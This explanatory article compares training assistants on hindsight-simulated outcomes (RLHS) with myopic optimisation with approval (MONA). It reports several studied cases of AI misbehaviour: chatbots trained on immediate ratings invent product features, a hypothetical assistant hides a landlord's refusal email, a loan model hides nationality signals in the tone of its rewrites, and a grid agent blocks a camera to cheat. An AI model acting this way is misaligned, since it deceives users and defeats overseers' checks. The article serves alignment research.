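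In a study of real users, a researcher may notice that a tenant has received the wrong deadline before she acts on it. The researcher should tell her, and so can't observe how she would have rated the answer after missing the deadline. Research on serious mistakes therefore has to rely mostly on simulations and on conversations in which the harm has already happened.

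## Do ratings given after the outcome train better assistants?

Hindsight ratings from real users are slow to collect, so Liang and colleagues simulate what happens after a user acts on an answer. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), produced the better of the two chatbots that people tried in the mock shop, but most of the evidence for it comes from simulated customers.

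### How the training works

Each training example is a comparison between two chatbots:

1. A language model playing a customer asks each chatbot about three products.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A world model, which is a language model that predicts consequences, simulates the result, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer, now knowing the result, chooses which chatbot gave the more satisfactory service.

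Training on immediate feedback leaves out step 3. In the main experiments, the large model Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model. It produced 11,000 comparisons each for the shop, a chatbot that recommended restaurants, and a chatbot that recommended online courses.

Liang and colleagues tested two levels of hindsight. With partial hindsight, customers learn only about the product they bought. With oracle hindsight, they learn about all three products, so the customer who overpaid for a dishwasher would have found out about the cheaper one.

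### Foresight value and hindsight value

The argument for RLHS depends on who predicts the consequences of an answer. Call the user's state of mind after the conversation *z* and the true state of the world *s*, which includes whether a television can play 3D films. Her expected utility, EU(*s*, *z*), depends on both, because *z* affects what she buys and *s* determines how well it works. Liang and colleagues define two averages of this utility:

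foresight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from the user's beliefs *b*(*s* | *z*)

hindsight value = average of EU(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from the world model's beliefs *P*(*s* | *w*)

The user's beliefs depend on *z*, so the assistant can change them. The world model's beliefs depend on its own information, *w*, so what the assistant tells the user can't change them if *w* doesn't include the conversation.

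Suppose a customer is about to buy the $953 television, and the world model gives it a 30% chance of being able to play 3D films. Buying it is worth 1 if it can and −1 if it can't. If the chatbot's claims have made her 90% sure that it can, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A bolder claim that makes her completely sure raises the foresight value to 1 but leaves the hindsight value at −0.4.

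The assistant can still raise the hindsight value by changing what the shopper does. Training should reward it for admitting that it doesn't know whether the cheap television plays 3D films, because she may then buy a suitable one instead.

### How far ahead the evaluator has to see

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and Liang and colleagues prove a theorem about what it misses. Suppose the evaluator sees *N* steps of consequences. Each step brings a reward between *r*min and *r*max, and each later step counts for less by a factor γ, which is below 1. The rewards after step *N* can change the difference between two answers by at most

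*e*(*N*) = γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ)

The theorem assumes that the evaluator is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that she usually picks the better option and makes fewer mistakes when the difference is large. If answers A and B start from the same information and have long-run rewards *R*A and *R*B, the probability that she prefers A lies between

σ(β(*R*A − *R*B − *e*(*N*))) and σ(β(*R*A − *R*B + *e*(*N*)))

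Here β measures how consistent she is, and σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns a difference into a probability. As *N* grows, *e*(*N*) shrinks towards zero, so her choices become as good as those of someone who saw every consequence.

For example, let rewards run from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and let A be better by 1. Someone who saw everything would choose A 73% of the time. After 10 steps, the theorem guarantees only that the chance of choosing A is between 11% and 98%, but after 30 steps the range narrows to 65% to 80%. With γ = 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the same range takes about 550 steps.

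The theorem covers only the error from stopping early. It assumes that the evaluator sees the consequences correctly and judges them by their total reward, which rules out outcome bias. It also doesn't cover the assistant's influence on the evaluator's beliefs, and that part of the argument depends on the two definitions above.

### Results with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots mainly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO has the chatbot generate new answers, scores them with a reward model and adjusts the chatbot in small steps towards higher scores. DPO adjusts the chatbot without a reward model, making the preferred answer in each recorded pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

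The table shows the results in the shop for Llama-2-7B with partial hindsight. Satisfaction and true utility both run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 1.68 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| PPO | Hindsight, weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 | 1.46 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

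A satisfaction score of 0.97 is about 4.9 on the original 5-point scale. But a utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of these customers bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, since every other result scores zero or more. They would have been better off buying nothing. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell.

Hindsight feedback raised utility to 0.18, only slightly better than buying nothing. But a perfect score was impossible because some customers wanted a feature that none of the three products had. In one such case, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none did.

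With immediate feedback, PPO led to significantly worse purchases than DPO. One plausible reason is that PPO keeps generating new answers, which gives the chatbot more chances to find claims that the reward model overrates.

Liang and colleagues used the assistant's own model, a tenth the size of Llama-3.1-70B, as the weaker simulator for predicting outcomes. Utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Rough predictions therefore seem good enough in this shop, where the outcome mostly depends on whether a product has a certain feature, but predicting how a judge will view a tenant's photographs is much harder.

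The pattern was the same in the restaurant and course settings, where the chatbot was Llama-3-8B. Immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility, and hindsight feedback raised utility.

To check the simulated customers against people, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten shopping scenarios to 30 people. The model's preferred chatbot matched the majority's choice in all ten. That is encouraging, but a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would have about a 6% chance of matching all ten. The description of the check doesn't mention telling people how their purchases turned out, so the check may support only the simulated immediate preferences.

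Training in the shop also affected how truthful the models were outside it. On TruthfulQA, which asks a model to choose between a true answer and a false one, the model trained on hindsight feedback scored higher than the one trained on immediate feedback. Llama-3-8B showed a similar difference on two other sets of tests.

| Test | Before training | After immediate feedback | After hindsight feedback |
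|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: spotting invented answers to questions | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| TrustLLM: average accuracy on hallucination tasks | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| TrustLLM: shift in answers when the user's preference changes (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

Hindsight feedback raised the HaluEval score by only one point. Most of the gap between hindsight and immediate feedback exists because immediate feedback lowered the score. Sycophancy, shown in the last row, hardly changed, so learning not to invent product features evidently didn't make the model less sycophantic in general.

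### Newer models and related methods

These models are small and old (Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024). Liang and colleagues first presented the method at a workshop in 2024, and their 2026 published version covers the same three settings. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a recent, much larger model. Such a model might make fewer false claims about products to begin with, or it might be better at misleading customers when that earns a high rating.

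*Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later paper also led by Liang, extends the diagnosis by arguing that RLHF can make models indifferent to the truth, which shows up as empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims as well as sycophancy.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on records from four simulated businesses in which decisions have delayed effects. It uses a fifth business for development and keeps a sixth sealed for a single final test. The researchers can replay a business from a saved starting point, so they can study a decision's later effects without asking anyone to rate it. The experiments therefore train on consequences but do not replicate RLHS.

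*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses real people's reactions instead of simulated outcomes. Suppose the assistant tells the tenant that her landlord has 60 days, and she replies that the court's website gives 21. The method shows the model her reply and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word of its answer. "60" becomes much less likely, so the method treats it as a mistake and trains the model to avoid it.

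The tenant's reply is useful only because she had looked up the rule. A user who wrongly insisted on two months could push the model towards agreeing with her. Most people also write their next message before they have acted on the answer.

### Luck, errors and late harms

One objection to training on outcomes is that they depend partly on luck, and people judging human decisions have repeatedly given luck too much weight. The usual reply is that training averages over many cases. Suppose tenants who follow sound advice to sue win 70% of the time, and those who follow unsound advice win 40% of the time. An evaluator comparing one case of each looks only at who won, and tosses a coin if both tenants won or both lost. She will prefer the sound advice 65% of the time, so a reward model trained on thousands of her choices should learn to score it higher.

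Averaging doesn't help if the evaluator reacts to wins and losses unevenly. Suppose she rates advice to sue 6 when the tenant wins and 1 when the tenant loses, and rates advice to drop the claim 5 because nothing visibly goes wrong. If the tenant has a 70% chance of winning, advice to sue averages 4.5. An assistant trained on these scores would tell tenants to drop claims worth $630 on average, however many cases were in the training data. A simulation could reduce this problem by also showing the evaluator what would have happened if the tenant had sued.

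Errors in the simulator are harder to deal with. Liang and colleagues reply that the assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's predictions, because the world model's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. That is true if the world model isn't given the conversation, but the assistant can still learn to exploit existing mistakes. If the world model predicts that tenants with blurred photographs win 70% of their cases when the real rate is 40%, training will reward the assistant for sending them to court.

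Simulated users can also behave unlike real ones. The customers in the mock shop were language models playing a role. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse when tested with a simulator fitted to real human behaviour. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator did well with both.

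*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) found that simulated students barely distinguished between feedback that addressed their misconception and feedback that didn't. If simulated tenants respond to corrections in the same way, an assistant won't learn which explanations help people.

Testing an assistant on several simulators may not expose such problems. *MIMESIS* (2026), which presents a method for training user simulators, reports tests on a panel of nine simulated users and warns that simulators from different model families may share biases. It doesn't test whether its results carry over to people, and its measures don't cover effects on users' autonomy, trust or long-term welfare.

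Some harms appear too late for any practical study to observe. A tenant might win her $900 and find a year later that landlords are turning her down because she sued the last one. A simulation can skip ahead a year, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. The theorem that a longer view helps assumes the evaluator sees true consequences, not simulated ones. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss causes and effects in long, complicated processes.

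### Approving actions before their results are known

An assistant may also learn to influence the outcomes that evaluators see. Suppose the tenant's assistant also manages her email. It could hide the landlord's refusal, tell her that the money is on its way and get a high hindsight rating. This is reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way that the designer wouldn't want.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that works in the opposite direction from RLHS. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of immediate and later rewards. MONA ignores the later rewards and favours the action with the highest

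immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in the future, and it must not depend on the action's actual outcome. An assistant that hides a letter therefore gains nothing from the tenant's later satisfaction. To earn approval, it would have to persuade the overseer that hiding the letter was a good idea at the time.

In one experiment, a language model reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as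 having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that an otherwise identical English teacher had "very little disposable income". The model trained with MONA did not use nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, and based approval on how this simulated outcome scored. The hidden signals returned because the model learned to write summaries that steered the copy. They cite this as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail.

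The loan experiment shows that a simulated outcome doesn't prevent reward hacking. Using nationality made the loan decisions more accurate by the researchers' measure, although the researchers had forbidden it. In the mock shop, by contrast, the measured outcome was close to what customers wanted, so steering customers towards it mostly helped them.

MONA has the opposite weakness. Farquhar and colleagues prove that it removes the incentive to control later rewards, but it leaves the incentive to influence the current approval. An overseer who doesn't know California's rules could still approve the confident 60-day answer. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't solve sycophancy, because a flattering answer earns its reward in a single step. They would handle such answers in other ways, such as by giving evaluators better help in judging them. They think this would be safer than hindsight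 feedback for future systems with superhuman abilities, but they don't recommend MONA for current systems.

The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on what the assistant can do. If it only answers a question and the user then acts, the main danger is that the user believes something false, which RLHS addresses directly. An assistant that takes many actions itself has more opportunities to tamper with the evidence, which makes approval given in advance more attractive.

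A drawback of relying on that approval is that an assistant can't learn good strategies the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that baffled experts until the game was over. A system trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn that move.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined how much MONA's results depend on the quality of the approval. The test is a simple grid game in which a program should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the program can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. In the original researchers' data, the program cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training, but after MONA with ideal approval it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

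When Heath replaced the ideal approval with predictions from a trained model, the best version still didn't cheat, but it did what it was supposed to only 11.9% of the time. The low figure may be due to short training, since these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. There were also few chances to see whether the program would cheat, because it rarely completed the task.
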